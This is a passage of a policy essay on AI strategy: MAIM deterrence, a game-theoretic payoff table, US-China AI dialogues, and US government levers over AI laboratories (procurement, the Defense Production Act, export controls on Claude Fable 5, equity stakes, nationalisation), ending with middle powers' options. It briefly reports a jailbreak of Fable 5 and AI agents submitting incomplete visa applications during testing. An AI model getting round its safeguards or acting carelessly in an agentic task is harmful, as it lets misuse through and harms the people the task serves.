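Even a government that knew everything about a rival's AI project would have to decide when to act. AI progress has no unmistakable event comparable to a nuclear test. The clearest red line in *Superintelligence Strategy* is fully autonomous AI research, as distinct from today's research by people with AI assistance. However, a laboratory can move gradually from one to the other, so there may be no particular day on which it crosses the line. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about loss of control of AI, describes MAIM's red lines as unclear and impossible to monitor.

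The threat must also be believable. Under nuclear deterrence, a government has to convince its enemy that it would retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, it has to convince a rival that it would strike first, at a project that has not yet harmed anyone, and accept whatever retaliation follows. History gives some reason to doubt that governments would do this. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States did neither, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. Governments that have bombed another country's nuclear programme, as Israel did in Iraq in 1981, have generally chosen opponents without nuclear weapons.

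Defenders of MAIM can answer that superintelligence would raise the stakes. Leaders who believed that a rival's project would end their country's independence might take risks that American presidents refused to take in the 1960s. MIRI sees the same stakes as a source of instability, because leaders would have poor information, and a small change in what they believed could lead them to attack a project they had tolerated.

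Hidden cyberattacks are less risky for the attacker because it can deny them. But deterrence works by changing what the other side expects, and a government that does not know it was sabotaged learns nothing about the threat. Training runs also fail on their own, so a government might blame a rival for an ordinary fault. Wildeford lists the difficulty of identifying the attacker as one way in which AI lacks the conditions that made nuclear deterrence work.

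### What sabotage can destroy

The target of a successful attack might lose months of training, or a data centre that took years to build. It would probably not lose its weights, because its engineers could keep copies in several places, and its researchers would remember what they had learned. MIRI doubts that sabotage could deny a rival progress. Stuxnet damaged Iran's centrifuges, but Iran went on enriching uranium. An attacker would probably have to strike repeatedly against an opponent who was now expecting it. If a project ran in several allied countries, the attacker would have to hit sites in all of them. If someone published the weights, no attack could undo the release.

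Sabotage can be valuable even if it only delays a project. Surviving model weights are of little use without chips, and a country that has lost its largest data centres cannot replace them quickly. A six-month delay might let the attacking state catch up during a fast intelligence explosion, and so remove the danger of domination, but it would change little in a slow one, where there would also be less to fear. Sabotage would therefore help most when progress is fast, which is also when it is hardest to follow.

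In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), who had worked closely on the original paper, defended AI deterrence after months of debate. They argue that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. States will therefore be tempted to sabotage rival projects with or without a doctrine, and the right measures could turn that temptation into stable deterrence.

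That is a good reply to people who think MAIM is too dangerous to discuss, because ignoring the impulse to sabotage would not remove it. But it is a weaker reply to people who think sabotage would fail, since failed attacks would cause a conflict without stopping the project. The disagreement is narrower than it looks, though. MIRI agrees that MAIM frames the strategic situation correctly, but objects that MAIM as proposed would probably not be effective or stable.

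### An illustrative payoff table

A small example with invented numbers can illustrate when a government would race and when it would hold back.

Two states, A and B, each decide whether to race for superintelligence or hold back. A state scores 10 if it dominates the other, 0 if the other dominates it, and 7 if both hold back. Both score −20 if any project escapes control. If both race and neither project escapes control, each state has an even chance of dominating the other. Each project that races has the same independent chance of escaping control, so two racers create nearly twice the danger of one. The table gives A's expected scores, rounded to one decimal place. B's are the same with the names swapped.

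| Believed chance that a project escapes control | B holds back, A races | B holds back, A holds back | B races, A races | B races, A holds back | A's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.5 | 7 | 2.6 | −1 | Race, whatever B does |
| 15% | 5.5 | 7 | −1.9 | −3 | Do the same as B |
| 30% | 1 | 7 | −7.8 | −6 | Hold back, whatever B does |

At 5%, the states face a security dilemma. Both race and score 2.6 each, although each would have scored 7 if both had held back. At 15%, A's best choice depends on how much it trusts B. It should hold back if it thinks there is less than about a 59% chance that B is racing. At 30%, A should hold back even if B races, because a second project would mostly add to the danger. The best strategy changes at 10% and 20%.

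Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race might tolerate a 10% or higher chance of disaster. By contrast, they note, the senior Manhattan Project physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the highest acceptable chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. The example in the table gives their fear some support, because both states would race at a 9% risk without making any mistake in their reasoning.

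Verification can change the result even if the states' beliefs about the danger stay the same. Suppose that two states agree to hold back when they put the danger at 5%, and that inspectors might catch a secret project early enough for the other state to start racing as well. A state that cheats scores 8.5 if the inspectors miss its project and 2.6 if they find it. Cheating is the better choice only if the chance of detection is below about 25%, so even mediocre inspectors would be enough to deter it.

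This depends heavily on how much each government wants to dominate. If dominance were worth 20 instead of 10, each could expect to score 7.1 in a race, slightly more than the 7 they get if both hold back. The threat of a race would then deter nobody, however good the inspectors were. MAIM adds the harsher threat of sabotage. If sabotage left a cheat with a score of 5, the rival would have to detect and stop a secret project about 85% of the time to make cheating unattractive. Few of the critics would expect sabotage to be that reliable.

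The two governments may also disagree about the danger. If A believes the chance of losing control is 5% and B believes it is 30%, only A races. Persuading the more optimistic government would therefore matter more than further alarming the worried one, and would require evidence that both trust.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials have started to talk about AI risks. China's Commerce Ministry said they held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during a round of trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Xi Jinping then visited Washington. The White House fact sheet on the visit announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a separate channel for communicating about incidents (quoted in The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication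 channel*, 2026). China's account also mentioned a planned memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries.

An incident channel could reduce one of the dangers of MAIM. If an American AI system escaped and attacked a Chinese network, a prompt warning might stop Beijing from treating the attack as deliberate. But InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) pointed out that the White House gave no starting date for the channel and did not say which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share.

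In November, Treasury Secretary Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Shared testing methods might help the two governments agree on how likely loss of control is, but neither would learn from them what the other was building in secret. Trump seems unwilling to reveal much. After the September summit he told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he was "not looking to open it up" to China while it was ahead.

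Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called on the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and always keep it under human control. The next day Bessent told CNBC that both leaders agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", and that competition between the two countries would not affect this agreement, as Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

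Trump and Xi's agreement to keep humans in control of military AI does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that by 28 November neither government had explained how the agreement would work. In 2024, President Joe Biden and Xi made a narrower agreement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included it in its written account of the meeting.

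Bessent's version covers far more decisions but leaves "involved" undefined. An officer with ten seconds to approve a target chosen by a machine is involved in some sense. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless the two sides define which decisions humans must make.

The Shenzhen agreement, as Bessent described it, concerns how armed forces use AI. It does not limit what either country may build, and none of the announced measures provides for inspections. Three days before the meeting, the American Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in rented overseas data centres, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Bessent said the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their technological lead.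 Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

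## How could a state take charge, and how far has the United States gone?

Private companies build the most capable American AI models, so a US superintelligence project would probably begin with the government gaining control over some of them. It could try to do so under existing laws, most of which Congress wrote for steel, munitions or ordinary trade. In 2026 the Trump administration used or threatened to use several of these laws, which gives some idea of how much control each one offers and where a company can resist.

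### Procurement

The mildest way for a government to exert control is through its own spending. Without a new law, an agency can refuse to buy from a company that rejects its terms. A company with plenty of other customers can give up the government's business, unless the government deters those customers too.

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that, within 180 days, all of his department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". Anthropic's contract, which the Pentagon had accepted, ruled out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the company refused to drop those limits. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that on 24 February Hegseth gave the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until that Friday to drop them. Business Today's *Trump vs Anthropic* (2026) reports that on that Friday President Trump ordered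 all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's tools. Hegseth also designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that officials normally reserve for suppliers whose products a foreign adversary might sabotage. Lawfare, a publication on national-security law, reported that the company would continue to serve the military during a six-month transition.

The designation would have forced Amazon, Google, Nvidia and others to cut business ties with Anthropic, according to Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us*. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge ruled in its favour, calling the Pentagon's conduct "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation".

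The Pentagon did have a real grievance. Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, complained that the military had come to depend on one provider that wanted to "insert their policy preferences in the middle of an operation". A government that needs a supplier's permission during a war does not have sovereign control of its AI. But the Pentagon solved that problem by buying from someone else. OpenAI signed a contract allowing "all lawful purposes". The contract excludes autonomous weapons and mass surveillance only where law or department policy already requires human control. Competition between the laboratories gave the government most of what it wanted without having to compel them.

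### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act (DPA) dates from 1950, the first year of the Korean War, and lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Three of its powers could apply to AI:

- Priority orders move a government contract ahead of a company's other work. An AI company would have to serve the government first, but with the same product that everyone else gets.
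- Under the compelled-contract and allocation powers, the president can make a company accept work and can distribute "materials, services, and facilities" on conditions he sets. During the Korean War the government used allocation to ration aluminium and copper.
- The government can also demand information. In 2023 President Biden used this power to make AI companies report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights, under an order that Trump revoked in January 2025.

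Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the second kind of power, which presidents have barely used since the Korean War. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks the legality of using it depends on what the government demands.

If Hegseth only wanted Claude without the contractual limits, the government could argue that it was asking for the same model weights on different terms. Anthropic could answer that it doesn't sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone, so the government was demanding a new product, which the Act does not clearly let it order. Neither argument is certain to win, but Rozenshtein thinks the very broad wording of the allocation power arguably favours the government.

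An order to retrain Claude without its built-in safeguards would be harder to defend. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, and existing regulations normally let a company reject an order for something it does not supply. Courts are also sceptical when officials claim vast powers from ambiguous laws. In 2016 a magistrate judge in New York refused to make Apple help the FBI unlock an iPhone, though the FBI was relying on a much vaguer law than the DPA. If training a model counts as expression, which courts have not settled, the order might also violate the First Amendment.

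The Act is therefore a stronger basis for getting access to a finished model than for deciding what a laboratory trains next, which is the power a national project would need most.

No court has ruled on any of this, because the administration apparently dropped the DPA threat in favour of the supply-chain designation. Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), lawyers at Jones Walker, called the threat probably the most expansive act of AI regulation in American history. They were describing a demand that Anthropic redesign its product's safety architecture. Their description is too strong if Hegseth only wanted different contract terms, which Rozenshtein thinks is more likely.

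Officials may value the DPA partly because a threat to use it can work without a court order. In September Trump said that the Act and other security laws already gave the government power to rein in AI. *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026) reported that nobody had tested the Act on frontier models and that it would expire in December unless Congress renewed it. Both parties usually support renewal. But after Hegseth's ultimatum, the Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that turning the Act against American companies would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it, according to *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (Bloomberg Government, 2026).

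### Export controls and the Fable 5 shutdown

The Commerce Department can restrict exports of sensitive goods, software and technology. Under the "deemed export" rule, letting a foreign citizen use a controlled technology inside the United States can count as exporting it. Export controls can therefore give the government power over some domestic uses of an AI company's technology, as well as its sales abroad.

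On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government directive to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 was the public version, released that week, and Mythos 5 was the same model with some safeguards removed, for a small group of users. The directive covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the only way to be sure of complying was to switch both models off for everyone, so American customers lost access too.

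*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes this as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. In late June the government let "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5 again. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Gokkoyun, 2026) reports that it lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

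Accounts of the motive differ:

- Anthropic said the government's letter gave no details, but it understood that officials had learned of a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, meaning to get around its safeguards. The company had reviewed a demonstration, which found a few minor software flaws that were already known, and it said other public models could find them too.
- Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did not describe a particular danger. When the controls ended, he said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 and to ensure "alignment across the US Government".
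- Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, stresses that the government never explained the controls and points out that they followed the Pentagon's dispute with the company.

Zafar's chronology leaves room to suspect that the administration was punishing Anthropic, but it is not evidence of that. Anthropic's account is more specific, but the company has the most reason to play down the flaw. Lutnick's use of the word "approve" may matter more in the long run. No federal law requires the government to approve an AI model before release, yet for 18 days the Commerce Department acted much as if one did. Anthropic said it wants the government to have the power to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

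### Classification

A government that wanted to keep superintelligence research secret would need a way to classify it. Under the executive order that governs most US classification, officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. They cannot simply classify a private laboratory's research, although they can attach secrecy rules to work they pay for.

Nuclear weapons are the main exception. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about their design is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even if that person is a private citizen with no access to government files. In 1979 the government used this law to get a court order stopping a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb. It dropped the case after another publication printed similar information, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the law is constitutional.

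*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) considers how courts would treat a similar system for AI and a requirement to license models. It concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. If that is right, the government could more easily restrict access to the weights, the file a spy would steal, than stop researchers from publishing or discussing how to make a model. A project that needed to keep its methods secret would have to hire the researchers, or pay their employer, and make secrecy a condition of the job.

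### Equity stakes

The government can also become a shareholder. In August 2025 it took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel, mostly in exchange for grants it had already promised. In July 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5 percent stake, possibly held in a fund like Alaska's, which invests oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. OpenAI reportedly suggested that other large AI companies could do the same. The blogger thomaster cautions in *The State–AI Merger* that the parties had not finalised the proposal and might never do so.

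A 5 percent stake would give the government very little control, but it would create a conflict of interest, because delaying a risky model could lower the value of the government's own shares. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, thinks non-voting shares in a separate public fund could improve AI companies' poor public reputation. Holding the shares this way would stop the government from using them to run a company, but the fund would still gain when regulators were lenient.

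Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a bill that would go much further. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) describes it as a one-time 50 percent tax on certain companies, paid in stock. A public fund would hold the shares, with voting rights and board seats, and pay dividends to citizens. With half the votes, the fund could block most major decisions, giving it far more influence than the government would get from the OpenAI proposal.

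### A directed consortium

The government might instead bring rival laboratories into one programme, as Leopold Aschenbrenner expects. Competition law is normally an obstacle, because rivals that share plans and divide up work can look like a cartel.

The DPA offers a way around this by letting the government form "voluntary agreements" in which companies cooperate for national defence. In June 2026 Trump invoked this provision for munitions, as American missile stocks ran down in the war with Iran (CBS News, *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*). Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry* reports that the agreements let companies collaborate in ways that might otherwise be anti-competitive, and that this one took nine months to prepare. AI laboratories could presumably use the same provision to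 share safety research or chips. But a voluntary agreement only permits cooperation, so the government would still need contracts and money to make the companies work towards its goal.

The Genesis Mission is the closest thing the United States has to such a programme. Trump launched it by executive order on 24 November 2025, and the order compares the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. It directs the Energy Department to connect its national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in one platform for AI research, with the aim of doubling the productivity of American science within a decade. In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia. The programme uses AI to speed up science, but each company still decides which frontier models to build and keeps the weights.

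### Nationalisation and compensation

A president who tried to seize an AI company without authorization from Congress would face a clear precedent against it. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* because neither the Constitution nor any law gave him that power. The original Defense Production Act had allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953.

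Even with a law authorizing a takeover, the government would have to pay the owners. The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment bars it from taking private property for public use "without just compensation", which usually means the market price. In June 2026, Daily Maverick put the combined value of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX at nearly $4 trillion, more than half of what the federal government spends in a year. Buying only the AI businesses would cost less, since SpaceX also makes rockets and satellites, but the price would still be enormous.

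The government could reduce the cost by taking control without taking ownership. President Wilson did this with the railways in December 1917, and Congress then guaranteed the owners an annual payment based on past earnings. The government returned the railways in 1920. An AI laboratory would be much harder to return, because by then the government would know its methods and might have used them to build something far more valuable.

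In The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the law professor Ilya Somin argues that the Sanders bill violates the Takings Clause by forcing companies to transfer half their stock. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, agrees that calling the transfer a tax would not make it constitutional. It also argues that the government stakes Trump took in private companies set the precedent Sanders wants to use. OpenAI's reported offer avoids the constitutional problem because the owners would consent, at least if the government did not threaten them first.

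Smaller demands could also lead to takings claims. When California required AI developers to disclose information about their training data, xAI argued that the state was taking its trade secrets. In March 2026, a federal court refused to suspend the law because xAI had not shown that such high-level disclosures threatened any secret, and the company appealed, according to Lawfare. A company ordered to hand over a copy of its model weights would have a stronger claim because the weights are much more valuable.

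### The Accord, the Force and the task force

The administration's main steps in the autumn of 2026 relied on cooperation. On 29 September Trump hosted AI executives at the White House, where they signed the Accord, a set of safety commitments that includes outside audits. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary.

Five days later he created the Super Intelligence Force, which Jay Clayton chairs, to coordinate federal AI policy. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members:

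- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had criticised Anthropic in March
- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal hiring

The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its public mission is to keep America ahead in AI and protect Americans' interests. It is supposed to consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies. Its recommendations are due on 1 February 2027, when its 120 days run out.

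Clayton has given some idea of what they might contain. In October he said that Americans "want to know the government is the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk (2026). The Force was considering requiring AI companies to report incidents, after Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing. Clayton also said the government should stay informed without holding companies back. Learning about incidents afterwards would give the government much less control over AI than it had over the Manhattan Project, which a general ran.

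The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November to protect American AI from foreign states, international criminal organisations and fraudsters. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that the task force's leaders, Stanley Woodward and Stephen Weiss, answer to Attorney General Todd Blanche. Blanche said that American innovators would continue to power AI development, so he evidently does not expect the government to do it.

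### Congress and the November elections

The word "nationalization" appears in a bill before Congress, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced in the U.S. Senate on 29 September 2025. The bill would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department for models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over their code, training data and weights on request. A company that released a model without complying would pay at least $1 million a day.

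Under section 5(b)(8), the programme would also have to "develop proposed options" for overseeing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", if superintelligence seemed likely to arise. Congress would have to pass another law before officials could carry out any of these options. The bill also sets a lower bar for superintelligence than Bostrom does, because a system could qualify by matching human ability in most domains, provided that it could work autonomously and might change itself in ways that escape human control.

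In MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a researcher called the bill an exciting step with "a handful of small issues." For supporters of a national project, it might be most useful for giving the government legal access to the weights of frontier models, along with staff who understand those models. As of June 2026, LegisLetter's *S. 2938* showed no action on the bill since the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee.

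Besides the stock tax, Sanders wants a moratorium on new data centres and, with Representative Greg Casar, a ban on superintelligence. A public fund that owned half of OpenAI could help enforce the ban, but its dividends would give citizens a reason to want the company to grow.

The November elections produced new Democratic majorities, and Engadget expects them to investigate the AI companies' dealings with the administration. As committee chairs, Democrats could demand documents about the Fable 5 directive or the OpenAI talks. They could not make law alone, since Trump can veto bills until January 2029. Bills that have not passed die when the old Congress ends in January 2027, so Hawley and Blumenthal would have to reintroduce theirs.

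### The case for nationalising the companies

Most proposals for nationalisation used to come from people worried about China, but the journalist Spencer Ackerman makes the case from the left. His *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026), published on 30 October, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction controlled by a few oligarchs. He quotes an Anthropic researcher who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. He attacks a draft bill that Anthropic supports, under which regulators would block a model only if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage.

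Ackerman notes that the public cannot see inside the laboratories, so it cannot tell whether the companies are building something catastrophic or exaggerating the danger to raise their share price. This is his best argument, because either possibility would be a reason for the state to intervene. But it supports mandatory inspection at least as well as public ownership, and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would provide inspection for much less money.

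After readers mistook his column for a call for a bailout, he answered in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* on 2 November that the government should take the companies without paying their owners, and that the DPA could be "the lever of victory". But the Takings Clause requires payment, and the DPA's remaining powers let a president place orders and allocate services, not confiscate a company. His plan would need a constitutional amendment, or courts that read the Constitution very differently.

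*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, published on Schneier on Security by the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, takes almost the opposite view of the companies. They think the laboratories do valuable work that may never be profitable, so the government should take them over if investors give up on them. Compensation would then be much less of a problem, because a failing company is cheap. But the government would be buying when the market had least faith in the technology, which is probably not when it would feel most pressure to control a superintelligence.

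Some executives have also discussed nationalisation. In early 2026 Sam Altman said it might be better if building AGI were a government project, though he did not think this very likely on the current path. Alex Karp, who runs the military software company Palantir, warned that companies that eliminate white-collar jobs and refuse to help the military will bring nationalisation on themselves. Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* reports both remarks.

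### The case against

The most serious objection is that the government might abuse the power. Reason argues that a government cannot be trusted to safeguard liberties indefinitely, and that giving it control over AI would be dangerous. The Anthropic dispute supports this. Two limits on military use survived until February because Anthropic, as a private company, could refuse to remove them, and it could go to court when the government retaliated. The managers of a nationalised laboratory could not sue their owner, and the president might be able to dismiss them. Ackerman objects that the AI companies are embedding themselves in the security state, but nationalisation in 2026 would have given the security state full control of their models.

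Supporters of state control can reply that private control offers no real protection either, since OpenAI accepted terms that Anthropic had rejected. They could also propose an independent board between the president and the laboratory, like the one Congress created for the Federal Reserve. The design of the institution therefore matters as much as who owns it.

A practical objection to seizing an AI company is that the government cannot force its researchers to keep working. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Many AI researchers are paid largely in shares, so seizing a company without compensation would also take their savings. Employing foreign staff would be another difficulty. The Fable 5 directive barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the company's own best models, and a secret national project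 would probably have to exclude many of the same people or spend months vetting them.

A state-owned AI laboratory would not have to pay civil-service salaries. The US government owns Los Alamos, where scientists designed the first atomic bombs, but a contractor runs it and employs the staff. A national AI laboratory could work the same way and pay well, although it would have trouble matching the value of shares in a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

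Adam Thierer makes the broader case against state control in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He observes that every major technological revolution brings demands for central management or public ownership, in the name of safety, security, jobs or shared wealth. This is a good reason to be suspicious of such demands, but it doesn't show that AI is no more dangerous than earlier technologies. Critics also expect a government monopoly to make slower progress. That is a strong objection for people who want to beat China, but those who fear losing control of superintelligence may support nationalisation because it would slow progress. Supporters of nationalisation therefore need to agree on whether the government would take over the laboratories to speed them up or to stop them.

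### Where the United States stands on the ladder

Kalash argues that nationalisation usually begins with equity stakes, procurement, export controls and similar measures, and that by this definition the nationalisation of AI has already begun. By the same definition, the government has largely nationalised the defence industry, whose companies still have private shareholders and choose many of their own projects. His list is therefore more useful as warning signs of nationalisation than as a definition of it.

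On the ladder of state involvement, the United States is on the second rung, purchase and privileged access. It buys AI from private companies and asks to see new models before release. The 5 percent stake in OpenAI would only just take it onto the third rung. The Genesis Mission has some features of the fourth, a directed consortium, since companies work with federal laboratories towards a goal the government chose. But that goal is better science, and the companies' main research remains outside the programme.

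The Fable 5 episode doesn't fit neatly on any rung. For 18 days the government stopped Anthropic from offering one of the world's most capable models to the public, which a 5 percent shareholder could not have done. But it could not tell the company what to build instead, and it did not take the weights.

As far as is publicly known, the United States lacks several things that a true national project would need. Congress has not passed a law to create one, decide who would command it, or fund it. No agency has custody of the leading laboratories' weights or the authority to pool their chips. The president has not announced that the government intends to build superintelligence, as distinct from helping American companies stay ahead. The Force could recommend any of this in February, but Clayton has so far talked about reporting incidents and making companies responsible for the harm they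 cause.

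## Can countries other than the United States and China build their own?

The United States has no state superintelligence project, but in June 2026 its government showed how easily it could cut other countries off from the best American models. Its directive took Fable 5 away from users in London, Paris and Seoul, whose governments had no say. *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* (Key, 2026) says Anthropic reportedly had 90 minutes to respond. It compares Britain's position on AI with its Trident nuclear missiles, which already rely on American technical and political support, and warns that with AI the United States could lock Britain out altogether. The disruption was small because Fable 5 had been available for only a few days.

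*Who controls access to AI?* (2026), a column in the South Korean newspaper The Dong-Ilbo, compares the shutdown with 2019, when the United States put export controls on the Chinese company Huawei and firms in allied countries had to stop supplying it. This time the allies themselves lost access. The European Commission cited the shutdown as a reason for Europe to strengthen its technological sovereignty.

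These events made a choice more urgent for the middle powers, meaning countries other than the United States and China that have substantial resources and influence. They could try to build frontier AI themselves or try to make sure that someone keeps selling it to them.

### The Moonshot

The most detailed account of what building it would take came within days of the shutdown, from Anton Leicht, an AI policy researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, starts from three premises:

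- Frontier AI will give its owners a decisive economic and military advantage.
- The American government is too volatile for allies to rely on.
- Only the current method, which needs enormous amounts of compute, has a clear path to the frontier.

He argues that if all three premises are true, a sensible country needs its own frontier system whatever it costs. He disputes the premises and usually argues against this conclusion, but he thinks the evidence for the first two is growing.

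No middle power could afford the project alone, and Washington could easily pressure a country acting alone. Leicht would begin with the European Union, Canada and Australia. He would also invite Britain, Japan and South Korea, but doubts they would reliably join, given their ties to the United States. Members that left could not take back most of the money, staff and infrastructure they had committed.

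The coalition's governments would own a single company that worked like an American AI laboratory, with a few star researchers in charge. Each government would appoint a "project czar" to deal with the company but stay out of technical decisions. The company would buy what it wanted from existing developers, such as France's Mistral, but would not use any of them as its foundation, because none has come close to the frontier.

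Leicht estimates the cost at about $500 billion over four years. His figures for the parts add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion:

| Item | Cost ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips, in secure data centres | 275–300 |
| Payments to keep voters, industries and host regions on side | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying teams and technology from existing companies | 25 |
| Rented and repurposed compute until the data centres open | 25 |
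| Electricity, grid improvements and power generation | 13 |
| Access to foreign AI agents | 3 |

He warns that his chip and data-centre numbers "might be off by a lot", and some of his other estimates look optimistic. The data centres would need 5 to 6 gigawatts of power. At $60 per megawatt-hour, running them at full power would cost nearly $3 billion a year, as much as he budgets for electricity over the whole project. But even a much larger electricity bill would barely change the project's total cost.

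These costs far exceed the few million dollars that people often quote for training a Chinese model. Leicht explains that those figures cover only the final training run. A developer also needs compute for experiments, for further training after that run, and for the AI agents that write much of its code.

The staff would include about seven founders with pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars each, 150 senior researchers and about 3,000 others, mostly from the American laboratories. Leicht calls this kind of hiring "somewhat legal industrial espionage", because researchers take their employers' methods with them. He expects the opportunity to shrink as the laboratories limit each secret to fewer staff.

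The American government could stop the project by blocking chip exports. In response, Leicht proposes a "coercion shield", a threat to withhold things American AI companies need, such as chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML. He hopes that Nvidia, which depends on those machines and wants more customers, would then lobby Washington to leave the project alone. This is probably the riskiest part of the plan. ASML buys important components from American suppliers, so both sides could do serious damage, and the coalition would be using up its best source of leverage.

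Leicht thinks the project might release a frontier model within two years of its launch if all goes well. His own examples give reason to doubt this. He notes that xAI now rents computing power to Anthropic and that Meta's superintelligence laboratory has struggled with internal conflict. Both companies were much closer to the frontier than the coalition would be at its start.

He does not expect any of this to happen, because persuading cautious governments to spend $500 billion on a technology they consider speculative seems hopeless to him. He says readers can take the essay either as a plan or as proof that no plan would work. For now he still prefers access deals, American investment and better use of imported AI.

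### Is second-best useful?

Many governments would rather pay for a "fast follower", a developer that stays some months behind the leaders at a fraction of the cost. Leicht thinks this is the wrong approach. If the United States keeps selling its best models, other countries can import them. If it restricts access to them, followers can no longer study those models or train on their outputs, so they will fall further behind.

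His argument leaves out the cases in between, including the one that prompted his essay. The Fable 5 controls lasted 18 days, and a hospital network that lost its AI supplier for that long would find a domestic model very useful, even one six months behind the frontier. A fast follower therefore makes sense as insurance against interruptions, price rises and political threats. If his first premise is right, though, it would offer little protection against a rival with superintelligence.

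### Access, leverage and specialisation

Most policy institutes advise middle powers not to try to match the frontier. Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, describes four alternatives:

- A country can specialise until others cannot easily replace it. ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, which gives the Netherlands influence far beyond its size. The difficulty is guessing which niche will matter in the 2030s.
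- It can align with one superpower, as the United Arab Emirates (UAE) has with the United States, in return for chips and models. It then has little room to manoeuvre if that superpower's priorities change.
- It can share costs and bargaining power with other countries, as EU members do. This works best when the partners trust each other and face the same threats.
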